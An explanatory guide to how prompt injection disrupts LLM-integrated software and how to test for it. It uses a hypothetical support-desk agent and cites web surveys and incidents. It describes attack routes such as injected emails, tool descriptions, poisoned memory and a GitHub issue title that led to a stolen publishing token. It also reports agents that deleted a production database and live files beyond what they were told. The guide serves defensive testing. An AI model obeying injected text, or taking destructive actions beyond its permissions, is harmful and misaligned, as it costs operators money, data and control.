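# Software disruption caused by prompt injection: how it happens and how to test for it

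## What prompt injection is and how it disrupts software

Prompt injection is text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against the wishes of the developer or user. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many companies now run LLM-integrated software, which sends text to an LLM and acts on the output. Besides corrupting an answer shown to a user, an injected instruction can trigger a payment or delay a queue, because other programs use the model's output before a person reads it.

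### A support desk

An online shop might use a model to handle its support email. A program sends the text of each incoming email to the model, along with the shop's standing instructions. The model returns a category (such as damaged goods or late delivery), an order number and a refund amount. The program then opens a ticket in the shop's database, calls a refund tool if a refund seems due, and replies to the customer, all without anyone at the shop reading the email first.

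A downstream component is anything that acts on the model's output. At the support desk, the downstream components are the parser that extracts the three values from the model's answer, the ticket database, the refund tool and the mail server. Larger systems may also include a queue or a second agent. The refund tool pays based on the order number and amount it receives, without ever receiving the email.

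### One text and no firm boundary inside it

To get its three values, the program has to build a prompt. It combines the developer's instructions (which categories exist, what format the answer must have) with the email and sends them as one text. Chat-style interfaces use special markers to divide this text into roles, such as "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for requests and "tool" for the results of earlier actions, but the model still receives a single sequence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications to the fact that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels.

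Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that engineers learned to prevent with parameterised queries. These queries send the command and the outsider's value to the database engine separately, so the engine can never run the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this defence doesn't work for LLMs because they predict each token from all the text so far, without separating commands from values. David C prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and expects that some of the risk will always remain.

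Training models to give the system text priority over other text helps up to a point, but *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing enforces that order. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

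*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) measured how far models depart from the intended order of priority among instructions, using harmless instructions that no reply could obey all at once. The study gave 14 open-weight (downloadable) models tasks in which up to five sources disagreed: the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. Code scored almost 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines shared one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, the range was 23 to 63%. When the operator's policy came first, in the system message, every Qwen model followed the later line in most conflicts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all. A prompt layout that makes one model follow the operator's policy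 may therefore fail on another.

In one of their trials, the sources gave conflicting instructions for writing the field names in a structured response, and Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. A program looking for the operator's spelling would have found no fields. Judging by keyword patterns, at most 2.92% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict flagged it or hedged. These were trivial disagreements over naming and file locations, so perhaps nobody should expect many warnings, but without one the program gets no sign of the conflict.

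Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that how a text sounds can outweigh its role tag inside the model. This would be a problem for the shop, which has no control over how its customers' emails sound. Ye et al. wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag a passage carried. They then ran the probe on a conversation in which every line carried the user tag. The probe still scored passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning at 85% for reasoning and only 2% for user text. This result comes from one conversation on one model, gpt-oss-20b, although tests on other models gave similar results. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least role confusion to 70% where it found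 the most.

### Direct and indirect injection

A prompt injection is direct when the person using the system types the instruction, and indirect when the instruction arrives in material the system reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker controls. A direct attacker has access to the model's input, while an indirect attacker controls a resource that the model will take in later. The two also tend to harm different people, and an indirect injection often harms the person the software is working for. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV to skew the score it gets from a recruiter's software.

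An injection in an email to the support desk is indirect, because the program processes the email on the shop's behalf. If the same customer typed the text into a chat window on the shop's website, the injection would be direct. The parser breaks the same way in both cases, so for disruption the difference matters mainly when someone traces how the text got in.

Text can cause prompt injection even if its writer means no harm. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, pointed to incidents in which retrieved text had accidentally triggered unwanted behaviour. A customer might unintentionally disrupt a support desk's software by forwarding a form that includes instructions for filling it in.

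### One turn of an agent

The desk described so far makes one call to the model and then follows a fixed script. Many systems leave more decisions to the model. An agent is software that repeatedly asks a model what to do next, carries out the answer and returns the result to the model. The model requests an action through a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding program to run a named function with given arguments. The model only writes the request. As Evertz and colleagues describe it, ordinary code around the model intercepts the request, executes it and feeds the result back as input.

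If the shop rebuilt its desk as an agent, one turn would go like this:

1. The program joins the shop's instructions, a description of the available tools and the email into a prompt. Outside text enters here.
2. The model produces output, either plain prose or a tool call, for instance a request to refund a certain amount on a certain order.
3. The program parses the output. Here a fault can first pass into ordinary software. Output in the wrong format stops the parser, and output in the right format with a wrong value goes through as good data.
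4. The program runs the tool call. Now the fault can become a side effect, a change outside the model that may be hard to undo. The money has left the account.
5. The tool returns a result. It may be a confirmation, an error message or a stored record, and the record may hold text that another outsider wrote.
6. The program adds the result to the next prompt, and the cycle starts again until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it. A fault from one turn can shape the next one here, and a misleading error message may set off the same call again.

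A call can pass the check at step 3 without being authorised. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a call's syntactic validity, meaning that it fits the tool's interface, from its authorisation, meaning that the task permits this action with these values. A refund of 400 euros on a 40-euro order is syntactically valid, so the refund tool will pay it unless other code compares the amount with the order.

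Step 6 matters because injected text can keep affecting the agent after one turn. In most of the cases that Greshake and colleagues tried, its influence lasted for the whole conversation. NIST uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect injections that make an agent take unintended, harmful actions. The worst possible harm depends on which tools the agent can use. David C advises designers to imagine that the attacker has direct access to those tools, which for the shop means imagining a stranger operating the refund system.

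### Disruption and data theft

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the victim loses. An availability attack denies other users "or processes" timely and consistent access to the system's outputs or functions. The support desk is an example of the second case, because a program there waits for the model's answer. An integrity violation makes the system perform its task wrongly, and a privacy compromise gives away information. Software disruption includes availability attacks and integrity violations, but not data theft, which is a privacy compromise. At the support desk, an availability attack could mean that a ticket never opens, and an integrity violation could put the wrong refund on it.

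The same customer-service desk could suffer either data theft or disruption. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) uses a very similar agent to illustrate an attack aimed at the customer database. During a theft, the visible work may continue as normal. Dong and colleagues had five model configurations prepare product offers from made-up customer profiles, while an untrusted memo claimed that certain protected details were required. Depending on the configuration, between 20.8% and 75.0% of sessions put protected details into the tool call, and the offer itself went ahead as normal. A disruption can instead leave the customer without an answer even though no secret data leaks.

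A test designed to detect data theft can miss disruption. Evertz and colleagues ran an email-based data theft attack 100 times on each of two Llama models, and it succeeded in 99% of the runs. The other two runs failed because of incorrect tool use. Those runs count as safe in a study of confidentiality, but someone testing for disruption would want to know what the incorrect tool calls did.

Published research focuses more on theft and hijacked actions than on disruption. Dong and colleagues exclude availability attacks, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, lists availability defences among the directions for future work. Most published attack success rates therefore don't measure how often software breaks.

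### The availability attacks on NIST's list

Vassilev and colleagues list three indirect prompt injection techniques that attack availability: time-consuming background tasks, inhibited capabilities and disruptive output formatting. All three go back to tests that Greshake and colleagues ran in 2023 on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which then used GPT-4. The testers kept the injected text off public pages by putting it in local web pages, which the assistant read through a browser sidebar.

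An injected time-consuming task makes the model do long, useless work before it turns to the user's request. Bing Chat often timed out without answering. At the support desk, one such email would occupy the program until it reached its time limit, if one had been set.

A prompt injection inhibits a capability when it makes the model stop using a function that still works. In the tests, Bing Chat often stopped calling its own search, though not consistently. In the shop's case, the refund tool would still work but would no longer receive any calls, so the tool's error log would stay empty.

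Disruptive formatting changes the form of the output so that the next step cannot use it. In one test, Bing Chat often returned its search results as bare links with no text. In another, it garbled its own search queries, which looked normal on the screen but brought back useless results. Sometimes it then made up an answer to the original question and cited the unrelated pages it had found. This failure is probably the hardest to catch, because the user sees a fluent answer with sources.

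Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. They wrote "often" and "sometimes", left the counting to later work, and ran the availability tests on only one product, which has changed a great deal since. They did remark that their injections were simple to write and often worked on the first attempt. The NIST list is therefore useful as a catalogue of ways to fail, but it does not show how frequent those failures would be in a current system. It also describes what happens at the model more than what happens after it. Under availability, it has no separate entry for a refund paid twice or for an injection that spreads through the desk's outgoing mail.

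### How one email stops the desk

Suppose an email leads the model to write the refund amount as a sentence instead of the number the parser requires. The model answers in its usual two seconds and its provider logs a successful request, but the parser rejects the value. The program treats this as a temporary error and sends the same email to the model again, with the same result. If the program handles emails strictly in order, every later customer waits. If it skips the email, the customer who sent it gets no ticket or reply.

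Another email might produce a well-formed answer with the wrong category. The parser would accept it, and the ticket would open in a queue where nobody handles refunds. A monitor on the model would show normal response times and no errors in both cases. Comparing the number of incoming emails with the number of opened tickets would reveal the first failure but not the second, which the shop might discover only when the customer writes again.

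## Tracing outside text to the parts of the system it can affect

To find faults like the stalled queue and the misrouted ticket, a tester needs an inventory of entry points, the places where text written by an outsider can reach the model. Each entry point has one row, which records who can write there, which model call reads the text, which downstream components use that call's output, what side effects follow, and whether anyone can undo them.

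### Filling in the rows

The column for writers should name the people who write the text rather than the systems that store it. For example, the order database belongs to the shop, but a customer typed the delivery note stored in it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that a source can count as trusted under a system's policy and still contain harmful content.

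The tester should note how each downstream component handles unreadable values and well-formed but incorrect ones. Vinay (2025) observes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that developers tend to investigate the tool when a model requests it with bad arguments. A completed inventory would point them back to the model's input.

The last column needs a rating for each side effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts whole deployments into four tiers, from irreversible harm down to errors that people can easily check, and places financial account management in the second tier, "significant but recoverable". A support desk doesn't fit in one tier, because the shop can refile a ticket in a minute and may recover a refund but cannot unsend an email.

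For the agent version of the desk, the inventory might start like this:

| Entry point | Who can write it | Model call that reads it | Components affected | Worst outcome | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email subject and body | Anyone | First call for the ticket | Parser, ticket database, refund tool, mail server | Later customers wait, or a wrong refund goes out | Queue yes, refund perhaps |
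| Attachment file name | Anyone | First call for the ticket | Parser, ticket database | No ticket opens | Yes, once someone notices |
| Delivery note in an order | Past customers | Call after an order lookup | Refund tool, mail server | Refund on the wrong order | Perhaps |
| Courier's error message | The courier, and anyone whose text it repeats | Call after a failed lookup | Courier lookup, refund tool | The agent pays one refund twice | Perhaps |
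| Saved note about a customer | The agent, using earlier emails | Calls for that customer's later tickets | All | Every later ticket goes wrong | Note yes, sent emails no |
| Description of the courier's tool | The courier | Every call | All | The desk stops using a working tool for all customers | Yes, but the backlog remains |

### Entry points that are easy to miss

The first row is obvious, but someone who thinks of input as "what the customer wrote" could leave out the other five.

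Outsiders often choose file and folder names. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a flaw in a personal AI assistant that copied the name of its working folder into its system prompt. Line breaks or invisible formatting characters in the name could break the structure of the prompt and introduce instructions. The fix strips those characters, but the readable words still reach the model, so an inventory of outside text would still include the folder name.

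Outside text can also reach the agent through a tool's reply. An error message from the courier may repeat an address that a customer typed, and the agent reads it on the next turn. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, studied AI agents inside the automated jobs that run on code repositories. In these jobs, logs and the outputs of earlier steps can enter the prompt alongside the messages people write. Some jobs pass the model a whole event record, which can contain several fields that outsiders control. The shop would do the same if it sent the full email object, with headers and attachment names, when the model needed only the body.

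A stored note may not show where its text came from. Chang and colleagues warn that an agent may later retrieve a malicious rule from its memory and treat it as trusted guidance, even after the original text is removed. At the desk, deleting the email would leave the note in place.

Tool descriptions explain to the model what each tool does, and outside suppliers often write them. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists unsafe descriptions among the known risks of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The agent at the desk reads its tool descriptions on every turn, so one bad description could affect every ticket.

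Whoever compiles the inventory should look at the text the model receives, because the screen may not show all of it. For example, HTML comments and image metadata can reach a model without appearing in the normal view.

### Following the data through the code

An engineer can trace a desk with one model call by reading its code. For larger systems, static taint analysis can automate much of the tracing by examining source code without running it. The analyser marks the values an outsider controls (sources), follows them through assignments, function calls and files, and reports any that reach a consequential operation (a sink) without passing an effective check.

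Wang and colleagues, in their study of GitHub jobs, trace such a path through an issue labeller in OpenAI's codex repository, which works much like the support desk. When a stranger opens an issue, the first job puts its title and body into a prompt and asks the model for suitable labels. A second job extracts the labels from the model's answer and runs a command that applies them. The stranger's text never enters that command directly, but it can influence the labels that do. Wang and colleagues call this pattern Prompt-to-Script. In their other pattern, Prompt-to-Agent, the text steers an agent that can act by itself. The support desk fitted Prompt-to-Script when it ran a fixed script, and it fits Prompt-to-Agent now that it is an agent.

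Ordinary analysers can't follow outside text through a model call. They normally trace data through a function call by working out from the function's code how inputs become outputs, but no source code shows how a model turns a prompt into an answer. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two mature tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, never mark the model's answer as a source of untrusted data, so they miss any path through the model.

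Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, hide more links. Developers typically give an agent a list of tools, name a second agent that can take over, and attach a session in which both store information. The framework turns these declarations into tool calls, handovers and shared memory while the program runs. An analyser that looks for ordinary function calls finds none between the agent and its tools. AgentFlow presents an analyser that translates 143 such constructs from five frameworks into a single graph, which could also help find loops without a limit. In a sample of 60 projects, the analyser recovered 1,222 data links. Two existing agent scanners recovered none, because neither models data flow.

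### What the analysers found and missed

TaintAWI, the analyser for GitHub jobs, assumes that outside text in a prompt can affect everything in the model's answer. Of 13,392 workflows, it found 881 with a path for outside text, then discarded 362 because strangers could not trigger the path. Manual review confirmed that 496 of the remaining 519 alerts were exploitable. In 419 of those, outside text affected a later step through the model's answer. Without the assumption about answers, TaintAWI found only 103 of the 496. CodeQL found 76, even after the researchers specified which inputs were prompts.

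That comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own alerts. In a sample of 400 alerts raised only by other tools, the researchers found 13 real cases that TaintAWI had missed, and the total number of real cases is unknown.

Xu and colleagues tried a finer rule for tracing text through the model call. Their reviewers examined 353 pairs of one prompt input and one dangerous operation, and judged that an attacker's text could get from the input to the operation in 110 of them, so flagging every pair would be right 31.2% of the time. Their method, PRISM, first drops inputs that leave no trace in the model's answer, then uses another model to trace the code from the answer to the operation. The best version of PRISM caught 93.6% of those 110 pairs, and 72.5% of the pairs it flagged were among them.

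Most of that gain probably came from tracing the code after the answer. In a larger sample of 8,119 inputs, only 7.0% left no trace, so dropping them could not remove many false alarms. The researchers also judged traces from runs with plausible, ordinary values, and an input that the model ignores in such runs might still affect the answer when it contains an injection. For the inventory, it is safer to assume that everything in the prompt can affect the whole answer.

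Testers also need their own list of sinks, because these analysers look for security problems such as running a command. AgentFlow examined 5,399 projects and reported 238 with a path from a prompt to a sensitive tool. Two of its authors checked 100 reports and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 they rejected, the path was real but the operation seemed harmless, for example a file read or a read-only database query. Someone testing for disruption might want to include some of those, since looking up the wrong order changes no data but can still lead to a wrong refund. The sample that Xu and colleagues used had 26 pairs in which the model reduced the input to a category, and only 4 of them counted as dangerous. At the support desk, though, a wrong category can send a ticket to the wrong queue.

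The AgentFlow audit also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that the analyser had not reported, and found 9 missed risks. The causes included custom tool wrappers and tools that the program attaches only while it runs. A team that builds its agents this way should check those parts by hand.

Even a correctly traced path does not prove a fault. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) scanned 67 agent repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations. The analyser found evidence of a path from an input for 41.15% of them, and signs of a possible safeguard for 12.88%. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or limits on use. Cui chose which behaviours to reproduce, so the proportion may not hold for the rest.

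Failure to find a path proves even less. Cui's analyser found paths for 84.14% of file writes but only 1.87% of browser actions, and Cui warns against reading such gaps as differences in risk. Cui does not report how many real paths the analyser missed.

A model's resistance to prompt injection can also hide a fault that remains in the code. Xu and colleagues tried to reproduce every closed prompt-injection vulnerability in OpenClaw on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six still worked, and the researchers attribute the failure of the rest to the models' safety training. A row should therefore stay in the inventory even if the current model resists every test, because the shop may later switch models.

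### Does the attacker want the task to fail?

Once the tester has a path, the next decision is what the injected text in the test should try to achieve. Chang and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories:

| Dimension | The two categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | The attack arrives in one piece, or in several |
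| Presentation visibility | The user's view shows the text, or hides it |
| Instruction interpretability | A person can read it directly, or must first decode or translate it |
| Conditionality | It applies always, or only under a stated condition |
| Agent state modification | It leaves the agent's stored state alone, or tries to change it |
| Topic relation | It departs from the subject of the user's task, or stays on it |
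| Intended effect | It tries to change which actions the agent takes, or only their content |
| Original-task completion | It tries to disrupt the user's task, or to preserve it |

The labels apply to the injected text together with the user's task and the system, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. Nine existing benchmarks together omit 19 of the 144 possible pairings of categories from different dimensions. A good published score may therefore not cover the combination that matters to the shop.

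The last dimension matters most for designing a test. An attacker uses a task-disrupting injection to leave the user's task unfinished or wrong. At the support desk, it might prevent a ticket from opening. With a task-preserving injection, the attacker wants the task to succeed but with an unauthorised action added. The ticket, refund and reply might all be correct, but the system would also issue a second refund.

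To detect disruption, the tester compares the result with what should have happened. The ticket should be in the right queue with the right amount, and the customer should have a reply within the usual time. A log of forbidden actions is not enough, since it would not show that the desk had stopped working.

The task-preserving injection would pass all of those checks. To catch it, the tester has to record every tool call, with its arguments, and every lasting change, and compare them with what the task allows. Chang and colleagues note that passing a known-answer check, which tests whether the agent returns an expected response, does not rule out an unauthorised side effect. The tester has to check the arguments as well as the tool names because an expected payment call can send money to the wrong account.

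The test also has to run long enough to catch delayed effects. In one documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant completed the requested summary and asked whether it had helped. It stored the malicious instruction only after the user answered, so a test that stopped at the summary would have recorded a pass.

The labels describe what the attacker intends. A model may fail at the user's task while following an injection designed to leave that task intact, so the tester should record the intended goal and the observed result separately. Chang and colleagues did this with 40 generated cases in a simulated office. Two defences each let 7.5% of the attacks succeed, but the agent completed 40% of the users' tasks with a small classifier that detects injections and 90% with an LLM that removes suspicious instructions. A tester who measured only the attack success rate would have missed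 this difference of 20 completed tasks.

The worst-outcome column can help the tester decide which attacker goal to test first. If the worst outcome is a missing ticket, as with the attachment name, the tester should assume the attacker wants the task to fail. If it is a second refund, as with the courier's error message, the attacker is more likely to want everything else to look normal. The email body can lead to either outcome, so it needs both tests.

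## Using incidents and web surveys to decide what to test first

The shop has six entry points, some of which need more than one test, so it has to choose which tests to run first. Web surveys show which injections people have already published, and incident reports show what happened when agents had too much access. Neither shows how likely a particular email is to break the desk.

### Injections on the public web

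In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and Acharya (2026) compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and searched for them at 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched both the pages and their HTTP headers, the technical fields that a server sends with a page. To collect more examples, they also searched Censys and Shodan, which index internet-connected machines.

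A matching phrase is weak evidence of an injection, because tutorials about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers accepted every match in a header as an injection, since such wording is very unlikely to get there by accident. They grouped the other matches by similarity, inspected samples by hand, and reviewed the rest individually. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as injections, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

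Only the Common Crawl figures can show how common injections are. In that data, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Most of the 2,042 hosts found across all sources came from Censys and Shodan, so dividing that total by 24.8 million would overstate the rate.

The researchers then labelled each injection by its apparent goal. These are some of their counts:

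| Goal of the injected text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the output | 8,469 | 6,987 | 1,840 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, person or source | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
| Make the model issue destructive commands | 157 | 141 | 24 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | 10 |

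The first column counts every occurrence, so a site that repeats one line on a thousand pages adds a thousand injections but only one host. Corruption accounts for 55% of all injections and appears on 90% of the hosts. It outnumbers data theft by about 650 to 1 in injections and 184 to 1 in hosts. The rows overlap because one injection can have several goals.

Even the host column can count one decision many times. A single template, which tells the model to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. It seems more likely that these hosts share a server configuration than that each one is a separate attack.

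Much of the corrupting text may also be defensive. The number of hosts with corrupting text and the number with data-protection text add up to 3,635, so at least 1,593 of the 2,042 hosts must have both. Site operators themselves placed 78% of all the injections, and the usual targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web content automatically. The much rarer attempts to steal data or issue destructive commands mainly targeted customer-support agents.

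### From a web page to a failure

An injection on a page causes harm only if a system fetches the page and passes the text to a model, the model follows it, and a person or program relies on the result. The web search checked only whether the text was present. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which would never reach the support desk because it reads emails.

To test whether models would follow the injections, Khodayari and Acharya also asked 13 models to summarize 100 pages, each containing a different injection and presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page was reduced to plain text and 1.1% when the model received the HTML, which can reveal that a passage was hidden from human readers. Small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text. If the desk strips the formatting from emails before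 it builds the prompt, the shop should test the stripped version.

In six runs, the model warned about the injection but still followed it, so a warning in the output doesn't mean the rest is safe to use.

Another 654 runs ended in an error because the pages were longer than some models could process. That is about eight times the number of runs that followed the injection. A tester who noticed only the missing summary might blame the injection, but the same page would probably have failed without it.

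These rates may not apply to the shop's desk. The experiment covered only page summarisation and did not test whether injected text would affect the later actions of an agent with tools. Most of the injections were also fixed text aimed at any program that might read it, while someone who wanted a refund could tailor an injection to the shop's desk.

The count of injections on the web is also a minimum, because the search could miss text in other languages, disguised wording, images, pages behind a login and pages that sites show only to AI agents. Khodayari and Acharya cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, after the date of their own sample.

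### Incidents that the maintainers confirmed

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of an attack on Cline, which makes an AI coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up another agent to sort issues posted on its GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The agent's job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which had the credentials for publishing Cline's software. An attacker could use that cache to get from the first job to the second.

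The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published it on February 9. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active. On February 17, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed the AI assistant OpenClaw.

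The altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but a download did not necessarily harm the machine. Cline found no malicious code in the package and no theft of user data.

In response, Cline dropped the issue-sorting agent, stopped using the cache in jobs with publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific job. When it revokes a credential, it now tests that the credential has stopped working instead of relying on a dashboard.

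Cline's account confirms the flaw and the damage, and it explains how an injection could expose the token, but not how the person who used the token obtained it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the first access to an injection in the title of one GitHub issue. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database states that the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. The injection was probably the cause. A test that checked only whether the agent sorted issues correctly could easily have missed the injection, because the damage happened in a different job.

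In a near miss at Amazon in July 2025, an attacker used a GitHub token with too many permissions, rather than a document, to add malicious code to the company's coding assistant, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). AWS, Amazon's cloud division, then distributed the code in version 1.84.0. *CVE-2025-8217 Information* (Brine, 2025) reports that the code was meant to call the assistant's command-line agent. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025), it was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources.

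The code deleted nothing because a syntax error stopped it from running. AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, withdrew the affected version and released a clean one. Tests with hostile emails or web pages would not have found this route of attack. At the support desk, the equivalent would be a stranger who could edit the shop's own standing instructions.

In a separate bulletin, AWS (2025) confirmed prompt injection flaws that researchers had found in Amazon Q Developer and in Kiro, its AI code editor. In one, if a developer had a chat open and let the assistant read a malicious file, the assistant could run certain commands without asking. AWS responded in July 2025 by requiring a person to confirm those commands. The bulletin is evidence that the weakness was real, but not that anyone used it to attack a customer.

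### Similar damage without an attacker

On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was working on a test environment at the time, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, and nobody reported an injection.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately.

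Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. Rental companies temporarily lost access to their bookings and customer records. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Railway had recovered the data by April 27, and it extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The OECD's entry from the same day, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss". Anyone who uses such a case to judge severity should look for later reports.

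PocketOS's founder also published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had acted on its own to fix a problem with a credential. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to a question and could have written something equally plausible if other text had misled it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 live files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, *'I broke something'*, TechRadar, 2026). InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While cleaning up, the agent followed them and deleted the originals. The deletion also destroyed the saved versions in the project's Git repository.

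SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same explanation. However, the three articles amount to one account, because both retellings rely on TechRadar's article and the story comes from one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

OpenAI has confirmed a similar error. Willison (2026) quotes the company's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users gave the coding agent Codex full access without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can change. The model tried to make a temporary folder by changing the setting for the user's home folder, then deleted the home folder by mistake. In Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), Sottiaux says this happens "extremely rarely"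 and promises more safeguards.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Testers could use these cases as leads when looking for severe outcomes. The count can't show that accidents are more common than attacks, because it excludes attacks. It also can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent tasks went well in the same period. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

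Deleted files look the same whether an outsider's instruction, a bad decision by the agent or a misread folder caused the deletion. The model may not be involved at all. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that allowed commands in a malicious project's configuration files to run automatically once a user had opened and trusted the project.

Which repairs will work depends on the cause. A filter for injected text would not have saved the PocketOS database, but a narrower token could have limited the damage with or without an attacker. If the support desk pays a refund twice, the shop should recover the exact text the model received and the list of tool calls, then rerun the case on a copy of the desk several times each with and without the outside text. If the second refund appears only with the text, the text probably caused it. If it appears at similar rates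 either way, the desk has an ordinary fault. Without a saved prompt, the shop may never learn the cause, so the absence of a reported injection doesn't rule one out.

### An order of testing for the support desk

At both Cline and PocketOS, the agent could reach a credential far more powerful than its task required. The shop should therefore list every credential the desk's agent could reach, including those in nearby files or shared storage, before ranking its tests. If the agent could reach the shop's main payment key, the worst outcome would be much more serious than one wrong refund.

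The shop can then compare the possible failures by access, severity and reversibility, which the inventory already records, and by exposure, meaning how many tasks read the text and how long it stays in the system. Turning these into scores and multiplying them would look precise, but the shop has no data to justify the numbers. It is simpler to start with failures that anyone can cause and nobody can fully undo, and to use exposure to decide between similar cases. Assuming that the agent can use only the tools in the inventory, the order might be:

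| Order | Failure to test | Access | Severity | Reversibility | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An email causes a wrong refund or reply | Anyone | The shop loses money or misinforms a customer | Refund perhaps, reply no | Every ticket |
| 2 | A saved note misdirects later tickets | Anyone, through an earlier email | Repeated wrong refunds or replies | Note yes, replies no | One customer's tickets until someone deletes the note |
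| 3 | An email makes the output unreadable | Anyone | The whole queue stops | Yes, but customers have waited | Every ticket |
| 4 | A courier's error message causes a second refund | The courier, and anyone whose text it repeats | The shop pays twice | Perhaps | Tickets with a failed lookup |
| 5 | A delivery note causes a refund on the wrong order | Past customers | The shop pays the wrong amount or person | Perhaps | Tickets with an order lookup |
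| 6 | An attachment name prevents a ticket from opening | Anyone | One customer gets no help | Yes, once someone notices | Emails with attachments |
| 7 | A tool description stops the agent from using the courier lookup | The courier | All customers lose that service | Yes, but a backlog remains | Every ticket |

Unreadable output ranks above the two refund failures that follow it, partly because corruption was by far the most common goal in the web survey and partly because the test needs only an email and a copy of the queue. It doesn't rank first, because most of the corrupting text was aimed at scrapers and a stopped queue is easier to repair than a false promise to a customer.

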